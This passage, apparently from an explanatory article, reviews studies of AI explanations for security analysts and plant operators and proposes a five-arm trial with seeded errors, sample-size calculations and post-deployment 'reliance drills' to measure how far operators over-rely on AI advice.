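| Two or three sentences of text | 71% | 16.7 s | 42.1 |
| What would change the recommendation | 78% | 21.2 s | 58.3 |
| Confidence display with optional text | 82% | 19.1 s | 49.6 |

Analysts decided fastest with text, but the two most accurate styles took longer and demanded more effort. The difference between those two styles was not significant. An explanation of what would change the recommendation might be, for example, that the alert would have had a lower priority if the source address had not been on a list of known threats. Some of these explanations had sliders so that analysts could try other values.

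Every participant saw an explanation with every alert, so the trial can't show whether any style of explanation is better than none. Rajhans also doesn't report accuracy separately for correct and incorrect recommendations, so the higher scores could come from participants catching more of the AI's mistakes or accepting more of its correct answers. Separating the two is especially important because Rajhans reports that novices sometimes accepted text uncritically.

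The study also reports that "trust calibration" rose from 54.2 with the confidence display to 77.9 with the combined style. The scores come from a questionnaire about trust, so the increase shows that people trusted the AI more, but not whether they trusted it at the right times. Rajhans works for Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software, and calls the results preliminary because the sample was small.

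Results at work can be less encouraging. *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations* (Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues) describes the deployment of an explanation tool for security analysts at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. According to *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026), analysts made limited use of the tool, and it did not improve their accuracy. Developers should therefore log how often people open an explanation, because fixing one that nobody reads requires different changes from fixing one that people misunderstand.

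Microsoft has run a randomised trial of Security Copilot, its language-model assistant for security staff. Ndichu and colleagues class the trial as vendor or preprint evidence, which they rank below peer-reviewed tests with working analysts. According to Hahn and colleagues, the improvements Microsoft reports are mainly in aggregate measures of how alerts get sorted and resolved, which don't show how the assistant changes individual analysts' decisions. A team might be faster because it investigates better or because it accepts more suggestions. Microsoft sells the product, so its figures need independent confirmation, which should include rates of over-reliance and under-reliance.

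### A trial with five arms

None of these studies isolates the effect of a language model's text on operators' responses to sensor alerts. A trial could isolate it by showing the same alerts to five groups, or arms, that differ only in what accompanies the alerts.

| Arm | What the operator sees at 14:05 besides the usual displays |
|---|---|
| Alert only | The time and the score of 41 |
| Attribution chart | The alert and a chart: flow 88%, current 10%, temperature 2% |
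| Placebic text | The alert and "The alert went off because the readings were abnormal" |
| Explainer's text | The alert and a message that flow and current have fallen, probably because of a blocked strainer |
| Text with seeded errors | The alert and, for some alerts, the explainer's message with one fact changed, such as a failing fan instead of a blocked strainer |

Comparing the explainer's text with the alert alone measures the text's total effect. The placebic arm shows how much of that effect any text that looked like an explanation would have produced, which satisfaction ratings may not reveal. Comparing the text with the chart tests whether prose is worth having, since a program can draw the chart directly from the detector's calculation. The seeded errors measure over-reliance under controlled conditions, but the analysis should also include the explainer's own mistakes.

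If every message in the arm with seeded errors were wrong, operators would soon learn to ignore them. Changing five of the 20 messages would keep the text believable. Researchers can then compare operators' decisions on those five alerts with decisions on the same alerts in the arm with unaltered text.

Researchers should run the study on a simulator and include alerts caused by real faults, faulty sensors and false alarms. The people who score the diagnoses shouldn't know which arm each diagnosis came from. Researchers should also choose the main comparison in advance and test the difference between the two arms directly.

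A medical experiment shows why different kinds of AI support should be compared directly with each other. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 35 medical providers to make urgent decisions about 12 simulated trauma patients. Providers made significantly more correct decisions with AI summaries and recommendations than with no AI support, even though some recommendations were wrong. Summaries alone brought no significant improvement over no AI support. However, the two kinds of AI support did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment does not establish that adding recommendations made the difference.

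### How many operators are enough?

Suppose operators respond correctly to 70 percent of alerts without an explanation, and a rise to 80 percent would justify the system. The usual calculation allows a 5 percent chance of a false positive result and aims for an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. The number of independent decisions per arm is then

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.7\times0.3+0.8\times0.2)}{(0.8-0.7)^2}\approx 290.$$

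Decisions by the same operator aren't independent, because a skilled operator tends to do well on every alert. If each operator handles $m$ alerts and the correlation between an operator's decisions is $\rho$, the required number of decisions grows by a factor of $1+(m-1)\rho$. With 20 alerts per operator and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9, so each arm of the trial needs about 842 decisions, or 43 operators.

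| Alerts per operator | Correlation | Operators per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | 43 |
| 40 | 0.1 | 36 |
| 20 | 0.3 | 98 |

Doubling the number of alerts per operator reduces the number of operators needed by only seven per arm, so recruiting more people helps more than lengthening each session. Researchers can use a pilot to estimate the correlation before choosing a sample size.

Five arms of 43 operators each would require 215 people, far more than many plants employ. Alternatively, every operator could work in all five arms, with four alerts in each. Differences in skill would then largely cancel out, and about 66 operators would be enough if the correlation is still 0.1. However, an operator who notices a seeded error may distrust all later messages. Putting the seeded errors last would keep this distrust from affecting the other arms, but fatigue and practice could then affect the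 seeded arm's results.

These numbers assume one main comparison. If four comparisons are equally important, a standard correction for multiple tests raises the requirement from 290 to about 413 independent decisions per arm. The seeded errors also provide less evidence than the arm's size suggests. With 43 operators and five altered messages each, the trial would reliably detect a drop in correct responses of about 15 percentage points, but it could easily miss a drop of 5.

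### Reliance drills after deployment

Operators may check explanations carefully during a trial and then stop after months of mostly correct messages. Hunter and colleagues propose detecting this with reliance drills, in which an organisation deliberately puts a mistake into the AI's advice and checks whether the user rejects it. The drills resemble the fake scam emails that companies send to test their staff.

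Before a drill, the organisers choose a mistake that a competent person should catch without help, and assess what could happen if nobody catches it. They may use several mistakes of varying difficulty, because one that is too obvious reveals little. After the drill, they correct any harm, explain the exercise to the people involved and decide whether anyone needs a warning or training.

When a drill tests operators with a wrong explanation of an alert, it is safest to change only the explanation and leave the readings, the alarm and the plant's automatic protections alone. For example, the message might give a fan fault as the cause while the display shows a normal temperature. A supervisor who knows about the drill can step in before the operator acts.

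Unannounced drills during normal work give the most realistic results, but Hunter and colleagues warn against them where decisions are urgent, irreversible or poorly protected by other safeguards. In nuclear command, their extreme example, drills should take place only in a separate training environment. Many control rooms would also have good reason to run drills only on a simulator, perhaps by replaying old alerts with altered messages.

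Drills may make staff anxious about being tricked or lead them to reject good advice (under-reliance). Mixing altered messages with correct ones would let the organisers measure under-reliance too, and if it rose after several drills, that would be a reason to run fewer. Hunter and colleagues offer a proposal with hypothetical examples, so whether drills reduce over-reliance in practice has yet to be tested.

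Results for one person also need careful interpretation. An operator who catches 80 percent of such mistakes would still have about a two-thirds chance of missing at least one over five drills. Pooling results across a control room gives a more reliable figure and makes it less likely that someone will get a warning because of bad luck.
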